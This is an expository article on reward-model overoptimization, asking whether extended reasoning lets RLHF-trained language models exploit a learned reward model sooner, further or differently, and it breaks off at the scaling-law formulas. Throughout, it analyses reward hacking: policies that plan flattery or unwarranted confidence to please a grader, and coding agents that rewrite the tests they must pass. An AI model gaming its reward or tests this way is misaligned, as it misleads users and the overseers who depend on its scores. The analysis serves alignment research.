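# Extended reasoning and the exploitation of learned reward models

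## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Developers of chat assistants usually teach their models what people like through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect judgements about which of two answers is better and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Then they train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A known weakness of this method is that the reward model is only a statistical estimate of human preferences and is wrong in places. Training the assistant hard to raise its score ends up rewarding the reward model's mistakes, such as scoring answers too highly because they are padded, flattering or sound certain.

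Many language models now write a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. The practice spread through mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, but developers also train these models against reward models. The question is whether the reasoning makes them better at exploiting a reward model's mistakes. A model might use its reasoning to plan an answer that scores higher than it deserves, or to write a better answer, which a decent reward model would also score highly.

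### Preference data and the reward model

Each item of preference data contains a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer the annotator preferred. Engineers at the chipmaker NVIDIA assembled 82,000 such items for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a family of reasoning models. About 46,000 came from public datasets. The engineers made others by pairing a good answer from a weaker language model with a bad answer from a stronger one, which they had given a slightly off-topic version of the prompt. These pairs were harder to judge, and the reward model would have learned little from easier ones.

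The annotator can also be a language model. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a reasoning model, the Chinese company DeepSeek used another of its language models as a judge, meaning a model that grades answers. The judge compared each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and the developers kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. They also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the dataset so that the reward model would not learn to favor answers just for being longer.

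The reward model is itself a language model, with an added output that turns a prompt x and an answer y into one number, r(x, y). NVIDIA fitted its version with the Bradley–Terry formula, the standard choice:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

The reward model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. If the first answer scores one point higher, the model predicts a 73% chance that the annotator prefers it, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. This procedure doesn't distinguish what makes an answer good from what merely tends to accompany good answers. If annotators pick the more confident of two answers a little too often, the model learns to give confident answers higher scores.

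### Training with and without thinking

The language model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. In a typical set-up, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt (eight, in NVIDIA's case), the reward model scores each one, and an update makes the answers that scored above average more probable and the others less probable. NVIDIA repeated this for about 800 steps.

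Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, set out the objective for a policy that answers at once beside the objective for one that thinks first. With π for the policy, z for the thought and E for the average over prompts and the policy's own outputs, they come to this:

Without thinking: maximize E[r(x, y)], where y is drawn from π(· | x).

With thinking: maximize E[r(x, y)], where z is drawn from π(· | x) and then y from π(· | x, z).

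Both lines use the same reward function, which does not include z, so the thought is not scored. NVIDIA's engineers remove the reasoning and send only the final answer to the reward model. If the language model never finishes thinking, they send the whole unfinished text, which usually scores badly. *Thinking LLMs* (2024) describes an early version of this arrangement, in which the thoughts stay hidden and the user receives only the response. In *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that most rewards for open-ended tasks still score only the final response, and they propose grading the thought against a checklist as well. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model gets only the final summary, while its safety reward model also gets the reasoning.

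Training changes a policy's reasoning even when only the answer is scored. The common training algorithms apply the update to every word the policy wrote, so reasoning that comes before a high-scoring answer becomes more probable along with the answer. This happens whether the policy used the reasoning to find the right answer or to work out what the reader would like to hear.

### Overoptimization

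The proxy reward is the score a policy trains on, and the gold reward is the score that stands for the true goal. Human judgements are the obvious source of gold rewards, but they are expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a larger reward model instead, as do many later experiments.

The two scores can diverge. Suppose an assistant answers questions about home repairs, and its reward model slightly overrates a confident tone. Both scores use the same units and start at zero.

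| Stage of training | Typical answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Rambling, vague | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 100 | Direct and clear | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Step 200 | Conclusion first, few hedges | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Step 300 | Certain, even where the facts are not | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

For the first hundred steps, the reward model is a good guide to answer quality. By step 300, a user who asks whether a wall is load-bearing gets a flat "no" from an assistant that has no way of knowing, and the reward model scores that answer higher than the cautious one. Overoptimization occurs from step 200 to step 300, where proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses the same pattern as an operational test and points out that exploitation can begin before the pattern appears. In the table, the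 gap between proxy and gold reward widens between steps 100 and 200, while the answers are still improving.

An exploit is a feature of answers that raises proxy reward without raising gold reward. Here it is unwarranted confidence. Length is a common real case. When NVIDIA trained a policy against a small reward model, the policy raised its scores by writing longer answers, and a reward model ten times the size largely fixed this. A policy can learn an exploit without any insight into the flaw. Some of its early answers happen to sound surer than others and score slightly higher, so the training updates make such answers more likely. An error in the score can be harmless. As Wahi notes, a reward model that gives every answer the same undeserved bonus still ranks them correctly.

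Overoptimization is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF that an overoptimized policy has improved at the proxy, on new prompts as well as old ones. The problem is that the proxy doesn't fully measure the intended goal.

### How far a policy has moved

Training steps are a crude measure of how strongly a policy has been optimized for its reward, since one run may take larger steps than another. Researchers often use KL divergence instead, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from its starting point. For each answer the trained policy gives, they divide the answer's current probability by its probability at the start. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio over the trained policy's answers, and it is measured in nats.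 If every answer the policy now gives has become about 150 times as probable as before, the divergence is about 5 nats.

The same measure applies to best-of-n, which involves no training and simply draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its divergence is at most about log n − (n − 1)/n, or roughly 6 nats for a thousand draws.

Developers can keep a policy close to its starting point by subtracting from the reward a multiple of the policy's divergence from that point. Lambert calls this penalty the main practical tool against overoptimization, though NVIDIA left it out when training against its largest reward model. How far a policy can safely move depends on the preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL budget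 or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Collecting ten times as many comparisons adds only about 2.3 to that logarithm. A policy that moves much further than the data can support risks optimizing the reward model's errors.

KL divergence has limits as a way to compare policies, because a policy can change in ways that don't affect its reward. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so they advise against using divergence to compare different methods. Policies that think before answering raise a similar difficulty. If divergence is measured over everything such a policy writes, it includes changes in the thoughts and is at least as large as the divergence of the answers alone. It can therefore be large even when the answers have barely changed.

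### Sooner, further, different

"Better at exploiting the reward model" can mean several things, and the evidence for each is different. Suppose we train a thinking policy against the reward model in the home-repair example.

A policy that uses extended reasoning might exploit a flaw in the reward model sooner. Its gold reward would then peak earlier, for example at step 100 instead of step 200, or after fewer nats of KL divergence. Testing this requires measurements throughout training. A comparison of finished models can miss the difference, because two policies may end up equally bad even if one got there in half the time.

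A thinking policy might exploit the flaw further than a non-thinking one, with a gap between proxy and gold reward of 2.0 at step 300 rather than 1.4. Gao and colleagues treat this gap as the extent of the exploitation. This requires both scores to be on a common scale and both policies to be under equal pressure, whether measured in steps, nats or proxy reward gained. A policy with a larger gap can also give better answers. If the thinking policy had a proxy reward of 3.0 and a gold reward of 1.0, its gap would be larger, but its users would still be better off than those of the non-thinking policy, whose gold reward is 0.6.

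Or it might find different exploits, such as praising the user's plan while keeping a measured tone. That would be sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. An average score can hide such a change, so researchers have to look for particular features in the answers. Bhaskar and colleagues did this in their matched training runs and also ran a separate test of speed.

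### What "more reasoning" can mean

The cleanest version of the question is whether thinking during training changes how much a policy exploits a learned reward model. To test this, researchers would train two policies from the same starting point, on the same prompts and with the same reward, and let only one of them think. Few have run that experiment, and much of the cited evidence concerns something else.

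One substitute is to take a finished model and let it think more, or switch its thinking on and off. The model's weights stay fixed, so the comparison isolates how thinking affects an answer as the model writes it. It can't show what a policy trained without thinking would have learned from a reward model. NVIDIA, for instance, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with half of each RLHF batch in thinking mode and half in non-thinking mode, and this mixture gave better results in thinking mode than training in that mode alone. What such a model learns in one mode carries over to the other, so its non-thinking answers don't show how a model trained only without thinking would answer.

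More reinforcement learning of any kind is different from more thinking, but the two tend to occur together. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) documents this in Qwen3-8B, an open model with a thinking mode. Training that rewarded only a correct final answer moved the model toward that mode. In a probe with 256 questions and 20 sampled answers to each, a single update was enough to cause the shift, and both rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones moved the model in that direction. A comparison between a reasoning model and an older chat model therefore mixes at least two differences, the amount of reinforcement learning and the amount of thinking.

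The label "reasoning model" can be misleading here. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at great length, but it learned to do so mostly from rewards that involve no reward model. Its last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and the developers added preference rewards only for the final 400 because they had found that training on them for longer could lead the model to exploit them.

### Learned rewards and fixed checks

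Those other rewards come from fixed checks. A program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs submitted code against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. DeepSeek chose such checks for its reasoning tasks because learned reward models had proved exploitable in large-scale training. NVIDIA kept mathematics and competitive programming out of its RLHF stage because the reward model's scores there were less reliable than a check. In an early run that included mathematics, results on a competition exam fell by 2%.

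Fixed checks can also be exploited. A check that a summary stays under 300 words gives full marks to a terrible summary of 299 words. Programming agents, which can run commands and edit files, sometimes rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass. Many reports describe reasoning models cheating in this way, but they are evidence about fixed checks rather than learned reward models.

Cases of policies cheating on tests are at best indirect evidence about how policies exploit learned reward models. A policy that cheats on a test can often read the test, try something, see the result and try again, all within one task. A policy training against a reward model normally can't do this, because the score only changes its weights after it has written an answer. The flaws are also different. Careful reasoning can locate a missing test case, but a reward model's bias towards confident prose is a small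 average difference in score across thousands of answers. A policy that is good at finding the first kind of flaw may therefore not be good at finding the second.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue for a closer connection in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They classify padding and sycophancy as exploits of surface features and test-rewriting as an exploit of the environment, but attribute both to compressing a rich goal into a simple score. They also argue that a habit of gaming one evaluator can spread to others. If so, cheating on tests would be a warning sign for reward models as well. It still wouldn't show whether thinking makes a policy exploit a reward model sooner, further or differently, because a unit test has no preference for flattery that the policy could discover by thinking.

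## Theory: what thinking could change

Most theories of reward-model exploitation describe only the answers a policy gives, not how it arrives at them. They are still relevant to policies that think, because thinking can change both the policy's answers at the start of training and how quickly training shifts them.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four ways this happens.

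Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a reward model's score is true quality plus some random error, picking the answers with the highest scores selects for lucky errors as well as for quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Gao and colleagues work out the size of the effect. Let X be an answer's true quality and Z an independent error, both normally distributed, and let s be the score, X + Z. Then the expected quality of an answer with score s is:

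E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Suppose that quality and error both average zero, that quality has a variance of 4 and that error has a variance of 1. The fraction at the end is then 4/5, so an answer that scores 5 has an expected quality of 4, and the remaining point is luck. Thinking could change either variance:

| Effect of thinking | Var(X) | Var(Z) | Expected quality at a score of 5 |
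|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Answers vary more in quality | 9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Answers vary more in ways that mislead the reward model | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |

So regressional Goodhart affects every policy, and thinking can make it milder or worse. But regressional Goodhart can't explain overoptimization, where gold reward falls as the score rises, because under this formula expected quality always rises with the score, only more slowly.

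In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the policy into a region where the relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. For reward models, Gao and colleagues suggest the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the preference data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the longest answer any annotator saw. Thinking could plausibly make this worse. A policy that plans its answers may write more elaborate ones than the preference data contain, and if annotators only compared answers from non-thinking models, the policy's answers may fall outside the range of that data from the first step of training.

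Causal Goodhart occurs when a policy optimizes a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Well-informed answers tend to be longer because there is more to say, but adding length to an uninformed answer doesn't make it better informed. A thinking policy could exploit such a correlation deliberately. It might write in its reasoning that answers with references look credible, then add references to an answer that doesn't need them. A non-thinking policy can acquire the same habit, but only by trying it and being rewarded.

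Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. In the standard example, which may be invented, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. The equivalent in RLHF is a policy that infers what the grader rewards and writes for the grader instead of the user. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that the regularities they had measured might no longer hold once models could. Thinking is most directly relevant to this form of Goodhart because it gives the policy space to reason about the grader.

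The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the adversarial category is too broad, and that it is defined in terms of agents while the other categories are defined in terms of statistics. The objection partly applies here. Suppose two assistants both tell a user that a wall is certainly not load-bearing. One planned to please the grader, and the other had just picked up a confident manner. The reward model gives both answers the same score, and both mislead the user equally. Calling only the first adversarial describes how its answer came about, which an experimenter who sees only the answers can't determine.

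### A plan that many answers share

The planning argument for faster exploitation has three premises. A policy can write a plan in its thought, such as "the grader will like a firm conclusion". The plan reliably changes the answer. The same plan works for many prompts, whether the user asks about walls, wiring or gutters. If all three hold, training can change thousands of answers just by making one kind of sentence more probable in the thoughts.

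The argument is weakened by the fact that a non-thinking policy can also generalize an exploit across prompts. All its answers come from the same weights, so an update that favors a confident answer about wiring probably makes answers about gutters more confident too. For a simple exploit like a confident tone, stating the plan before answering may add nothing.

Planning has a clearer advantage when an exploit needs several features at once. A reward model might give a large undeserved bonus to answers that open with praise, mention an expert source and close with a firm conclusion, but no bonus for any of these features alone. If each feature appears independently in 10% of unplanned answers, all three appear together in 0.1%. A policy that thinks first might write a plan naming all three in 1% of cases. If it then follows the plan, the exploit starts out ten times as common as it would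 without planning.

### How quickly a rare exploit takes off

How much a tenfold head start matters depends on how training treats rare behavior. Let p be the probability that an answer contains the exploit, and δ the extra reward that the exploit earns. It contributes pδ to the policy's average reward. Training doesn't adjust p directly, so it is convenient to work with the log-odds, ℓ = ln[p/(1 − p)], which can take any value. A small change in ℓ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, a step that *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) uses to study how fast policies learn to solve problems. The slope of the average reward is therefore:

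d(pδ)/dℓ = p(1 − p)δ

Simple policy-gradient training moves ℓ in proportion to this slope. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when half the answers contain the exploit but only about 0.001 when one in a thousand does, so the update is about 250 times smaller. An exploit that the policy seldom produces therefore gets little reinforcement and stays rare.

If each update moves ℓ by η·p(1 − p)·δ, where η is the step size, the number of updates needed to go from a starting probability p₀ to 50% is approximately:

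(1/ηδ) · [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)]

For small p₀ the term 1/p₀ dominates. With ηδ = 0.1, the delays are:

| Starting probability | Push, relative to its maximum | Updates to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | about 10,100 |
| 1% | 4% | about 1,080 |
| 2% | 8% | about 570 |
| 10% | 36% | about 130 |

A tenfold head start thus shortens the delay almost tenfold. In a run of 800 steps, like NVIDIA's, that could determine whether the exploit appears.

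Thinking can also affect how reliably the policy repeats an exploit once it has found one. Suppose a plan appears in a fraction q of thoughts, and the answer contains the exploit with probability a if the plan is there and b if it isn't. The push on the plan's log-odds is then q(1 − q)(a − b)δ. If the policy often writes a plan but fails to carry it out after a long, wandering thought, a is low and training reinforces the plan only weakly. Bhaskar and colleagues' speed test, built around the word "absolutely", is relevant to this part of the theory.

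This calculation leaves out much of real training, in which a policy adjusts billions of shared parameters and its answers differ in many ways besides the exploit. Many training algorithms also divide rewards by their spread within each group of answers. If the exploit were the only source of variation, this division would make the push proportional to √(p(1 − p)), and a one-in-a-thousand exploit would get about 1/16 of the maximum push instead of 1/250. The policy would still have to produce the exploit first, and with eight answers per prompt, an exploit that rare appears in fewer than 1% of groups.

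Proofs for more realistic policies support the same conclusion. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow, however accurate the reward model is, when its scores vary little across the answers a policy is likely to give. As this variance shrinks, the time needed for a given gain grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. A rare exploit adds only p(1 − p)δ² to the variance. The paper also proves, for a simplified kind of policy, that the same reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's hardly at all. A thinking and a non-thinking policy could therefore learn from the same reward model at different speeds, and this would apply to genuine improvements as much as to exploits.

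*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) analyzes how training changes the probabilities of individual words. In its analysis, training first reinforces words that are already probable, and improbable words with high rewards catch up later, once the probable ones have stabilized. A thought that makes an exploit more probable at the start therefore causes training to reinforce it sooner.

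### Drafting and revising for an imagined grader

A thinking policy can also search by drafting an opening, predicting how a grader would react, and replacing the draft with a better one before the answer begins. The argument that this increases exploitation assumes that the policy can predict the grader's reactions to some extent, that it uses these predictions to choose among its drafts, and that the predictions share at least some of the reward model's errors.

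*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n selection to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually the one who has most overestimated the item's value. The more answers compete, the more likely the winner is one that the reward model overrates. The paper proves that as selection becomes stronger, the average gold reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. Typically it rises and then falls, but it can also fall from the start, or fall first and recover later. By analogy, a policy that compares more drafts in its thoughts could pass the point where gold reward starts to fall, with no change in its weights.

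But best-of-n uses the reward model's actual scores, while a policy drafting in its thoughts can only predict them. Suppose it writes four drafts and keeps the one it predicts will score highest. With perfect predictions, the chosen draft would score about 1.0 standard deviations above average. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the actual scores, the gain is about half that.

The content of those guesses matters more than their accuracy. A policy has learned a good deal about what people like from its training text, and can use this to pick the clearer draft as well as the more flattering one. A reward model trained on human choices probably overrates some of the same things the policy predicts people will overrate, such as confidence or praise, and drafting can exploit those errors. Drafting won't find an error peculiar to one reward model, such as an inflated score for an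 odd formatting pattern, unless training has already reinforced that pattern. The search argument therefore applies to exploits that someone could predict from knowing what people like.

If the starting policy already drafts and compares possible answers, its final answers have gone through some selection before training begins. KL divergence from the starting policy does not measure this selection.

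### Honest improvement

Thinking also helps a policy write better answers. While thinking about the load-bearing wall, the policy might recall that such walls often run at right angles to the floor joists, and then tell the user how to check. As long as the reward model rewards real quality, better answers score higher. Training reinforces whatever distinguishes high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones, so a policy with many ways to make its answers better will get more of its reward from real improvements and less from exploits.

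In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that training that rewards only final results can teach a model a superficial shortcut instead of the reasoning that leads to a right answer. They argue that training will favor the shortcut if it is much easier to learn and predicts the reward equally well on the training data. More data of the same kind won't help, since the shortcut works there too.

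Chen and colleagues' second condition is demanding, however. They assume that once the shortcut is known, the reasoning doesn't help predict the reward. A reward model that merely overrates confidence doesn't meet this condition, because among equally confident answers the more accurate ones still tend to score higher. The argument works better for prompts on which the reward model can't judge accuracy at all, such as a specialist question where a wrong answer looks as plausible as a right one, because thinking harder about the facts doesn't raise the reward on those prompts.

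Another problem for the quality argument is that real improvements in quality eventually run out. Suppose that early in training, eight answers to the same prompt vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and half of them contain an exploit worth 0.3 points. The exploit is then worth about 0.3 standard deviations of the total score. Later, when all the answers are good and the standard deviation of quality is only 0.2, the same exploit is worth about 1.2. An algorithm that divides rewards by their standard deviation would now reinforce the exploit about four times as strongly. If thinking brings a policy to this stage faster, exploitation could begin after fewer steps, though from a higher level of quality.

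The reward model can also go out of date as the policy improves. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a large open-weight model, found that when annotators compared answers from early versions of the model, their overall preference depended most on whether an answer covered everything relevant. With later, stronger versions, it depended less on coverage and more on whether the answer stayed focused. A reward model fitted only to the early judgements would keep rewarding coverage after it had stopped being the main problem. The developers collected new judgements every two weeks, and a policy that improved faster because of thinking would need them sooner.

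### One score for a long thought

A single score gives little information about which parts of a long chain of thought helped. The chain might contain a useful fact, an arithmetic error, its correction and a plan to flatter the user. If the answer scores well, the training update reinforces all four.

Longer reasoning makes such signals noisier. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) examines a training objective that compares the probabilities two policies assign to the same reasoning. The comparison sums a difference for each token (a word or piece of a word), so its variance grows with the length of the reasoning and can obscure the useful signal. If each token contributed independently, the variance would be five times as large for 1,000 tokens of reasoning as for 200.

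This noise should slow exploitation, but it also slows learning of the intended behaviour. It delays small effects the most, because the number of samples needed to detect a bonus grows with the square of the ratio of noise to bonus. With noise of 1 point, a bonus of 0.1 takes about a hundred times as many samples to detect as a bonus of 1. A policy with long thoughts might therefore take longer to exploit a reward model's slight bias towards confident wording, but it would still learn to exploit a large one.

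Sampling several answers from each thought instead of one can remove some of the noise. *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) proposes this for models whose thoughts consist of numerical states instead of words, but the statistics are the same for written thoughts. Averaging the scores of eight answers removes most of the luck involved in any one of them. Averaging would also give more precise credit to a thought that reliably leads to flattery.

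The style of the thoughts can also affect how fast a policy learns. Before reinforcement learning, Reflection AI rewrote its model's example reasoning to be more concise and less formulaic. The model's starting score didn't change, but it then rose much faster under the same training recipe. The scores came from a judge calibrated to human preferences, which was separate from the reward model used in training, so at least part of the faster rise was probably real improvement. A comparison between thinking and non-thinking policies can therefore depend on which thinking policy is used, because two that start out equally good can learn at very different speeds.

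### What thinking costs in KL divergence

If thinking let a policy reach the same exploit at a lower KL divergence, a KL penalty would restrain it less. Thinking gives no such discount. Write π₀ for the starting policy and π for the trained one, and leave out the prompt. The probability of a thought z and an answer y together is the probability of the answer times the probability of the thought given that answer. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

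log [π(z, y)/π₀(z, y)] = log [π(y)/π₀(y)] + log [π(z | y)/π₀(z | y)]

Averaging both sides over the trained policy's outputs gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(thoughts and answers) = KL(answers) + average KL(thoughts, given the answer)

The last term is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative, and the joint divergence is therefore at least as large as the divergence for the answers alone.

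Suppose that training raises the share of flattering answers from 2% to 90%. If answers are classed only as flattering or not, the KL divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.02) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.98), or about 3.2 nats. Any policy that changes this much, thinking or not, must diverge by at least that amount. If the thinking policy's thoughts also drift by 5 nats in ways that don't affect how often it flatters, the joint divergence over thoughts and answers is 8.2 nats for the same behavior. A plot of gold reward against KL divergence would then make the thinking policy look more resistant to overoptimization, because its gold reward would peak at a higher KL, even though both policies' answers had gone wrong at the same point.

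A fair comparison needs the divergence of the answers alone. This is hard to calculate because many different thoughts can lead to the same answer, and the answer's probability is a sum over all of them. Researchers can estimate the sum by sampling, or they can compare how often particular features occur, as in the example. The second method gives only a lower limit on the divergence. Averaging over all tokens, including those in the thought, can understate the divergence. For example, 3.2 nats over a 200-token answer is 0.016 nats per token, but a 1,000-token thought that adds no divergence of its own lowers the average to less than 0.003.

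The "no discount" claim applies to policies that start from the same answers. If thinking already leads the starting policy to flatter in 10% of its answers, reaching 90% takes only about 1.8 nats of KL divergence. Less divergence is needed because the policy flatters more often at the start, which is also why take-off is faster.

The chain rule also shows that, with a penalty on the joint divergence, an ideal training algorithm would avoid any drift in the thoughts that doesn't change the answer, because such drift increases the penalty without increasing the reward. The resulting policy multiplies the starting probability of each thought and answer by a factor that depends only on the answer's reward, so its answers are the same as they would be with a penalty on the answers alone. Real training stops well short of this ideal, and wasted drift in the thoughts uses up some of the divergence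 that the penalty permits. In practice, a joint penalty may therefore restrain a thinking policy's answers more than an equally strong penalty on the answers alone.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies policies that earn reward when their answer agrees with the majority of their own sampled answers, under a penalty that adds up over every token. It concludes that training should shift the answer and leave the reasoning mostly unchanged, because changing a long chain of reasoning incurs the penalty on many tokens, while changing the answer incurs it on only a few.

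That seems right when a different answer would need different reasoning throughout, but a plan can be one sentence long. The penalty at each token compares the trained policy with the starting policy, given everything written so far. Once a thought contains the words "sound certain", the starting policy would write a confident answer too, so almost all of the penalty comes from the plan. Training can produce the exploit through such a plan or by changing the answer directly, in which case the thoughts contain no sign of it.

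Some developers avoid the issue by dropping the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used recipe for training reasoning models, leaves it out because a policy that learns long reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. DAPO takes its rewards from fixed checks. If developers also drop the penalty when they train with learned reward models, their thinking policies will have more freedom to exploit those models than a chat model trained with a penalty, regardless of what the thoughts contain.

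### When a KL limit fails

Even a well-measured KL limit protects against exploitation only under certain conditions. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this protection depends largely on how common extreme reward errors are. Very large errors are vanishingly rare if the errors are light-tailed, such as normally distributed ones, but heavy-tailed errors make them common enough that the limit can fail to prevent exploitation.

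If the chance of an answer scoring above t falls as 1/t³, one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 0.2% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least 2 points. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.03 nats. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 2 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while its answers are on average no better than at the start. When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty keeps raising gold reward.

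*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Optimizing the proxy does little harm when its errors are normally distributed. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true goal's, higher scores among the top-scoring options go with worse results.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores, using tens of thousands of random and model-written texts. The scores looked roughly normal, with one ambiguous case. They also used an automated search to look for token strings with unusually high scores. The best string was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. This suggests that such reward models have no outputs that would give a thinking policy a large reward gain for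 little KL divergence, although a better search might find one.

Light tails aren't enough if errors depend on quality. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre answers that the reward model badly overrates, however strict the selection. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the theory to errors that depend on quality. This dependence is the more relevant weakness for thinking policies, because persuasive writing helps an answer most when the answer has few other merits.

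Experiments also suggest that KL penalties offer limited protection. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a judge that did not reason, with penalty weights from zero to 0.1. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar exploitation at every setting.

Other measures of distance may work better. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, recommend Rényi divergence, which gives extra weight to the outputs whose probability has grown most. In the example above, the policy made some one-in-a-billion answers two million times as probable. That change is 0.03 nats in KL divergence and 8.3 nats in Rényi divergence of order 2. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the proxy reward bounded even with heavy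 tails, and in their experiments it kept proxy and gold reward closer together than a KL limit did. According to *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), earlier researchers had similar success with a penalty that mixes KL and chi-squared divergence. The chain-rule problem remains, because Rényi divergence over thoughts and answers together is also at least as large as over answers alone.

### What each argument predicts

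| Argument | Sooner? | Further? | Different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Yes, if the exploit is rare in unplanned answers | Only if a plan works more reliably than a habit | Exploits that combine several features |
| Search among drafts | Yes, possibly before training starts | Yes, if the policy's picture of the grader shares its errors | Exploits that people could predict, such as flattery |
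| Honest improvement | Later at first, but sooner if honest gains run out quickly | Smaller gap at the same proxy reward | Fewer exploits where the reward model can judge quality, no change elsewhere |
| Noisy credit | Later | No clear prediction | Large errors exploited before subtle ones |

Several of these effects can occur in the same policy. A thinking policy might plan an exploit early and still give better answers than a non-thinking policy because it also reasons better about the facts. To separate the effects, researchers would have to compare the two policies' gold reward at equal proxy reward, where honest improvement would raise the thinking policy's relative score and search might lower it. They would also need to know how often each exploit occurred before training. If planning and search matter mainly by making exploits more common at the start, a thinking policy should lose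 its lead on exploits that both policies already produce often. An exploit that needs several coordinated features would therefore test the planning argument much better than a common one, such as a confident tone.

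## Scaling experiments with a model standing in for human judgement

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human annotators and measured where its score, the gold reward, starts to fall. They also tested whether a larger policy overoptimizes sooner than a smaller one, which is the closest precedent for the question about extended reasoning.

### A reward model in place of people

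The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which had trained it on human preferences. Gao and colleagues used a policy to generate 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, and labelled the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of these synthetic comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized policies against each proxy, with reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and recorded gold scores during the process without using them as rewards.

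One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among a hundred answers, the top-scoring one was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a decent answer about potholes. Results for single questions are noisy, so the rise and fall in gold reward shows clearly only in averages over many questions.

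The gold model learned from human judgements, so it probably shares some human weaknesses. If annotators like flattery, a flattering answer raises both the proxy and gold scores, and the experiment counts it as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, not the mismatch between the labels and what people really want. Their method can therefore detect exploits that work on a small reward model but not a large one, though it can easily miss sycophancy.

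### Where gold reward peaks

The results follow two simple curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy, and R the gold reward, measured from zero at the start:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

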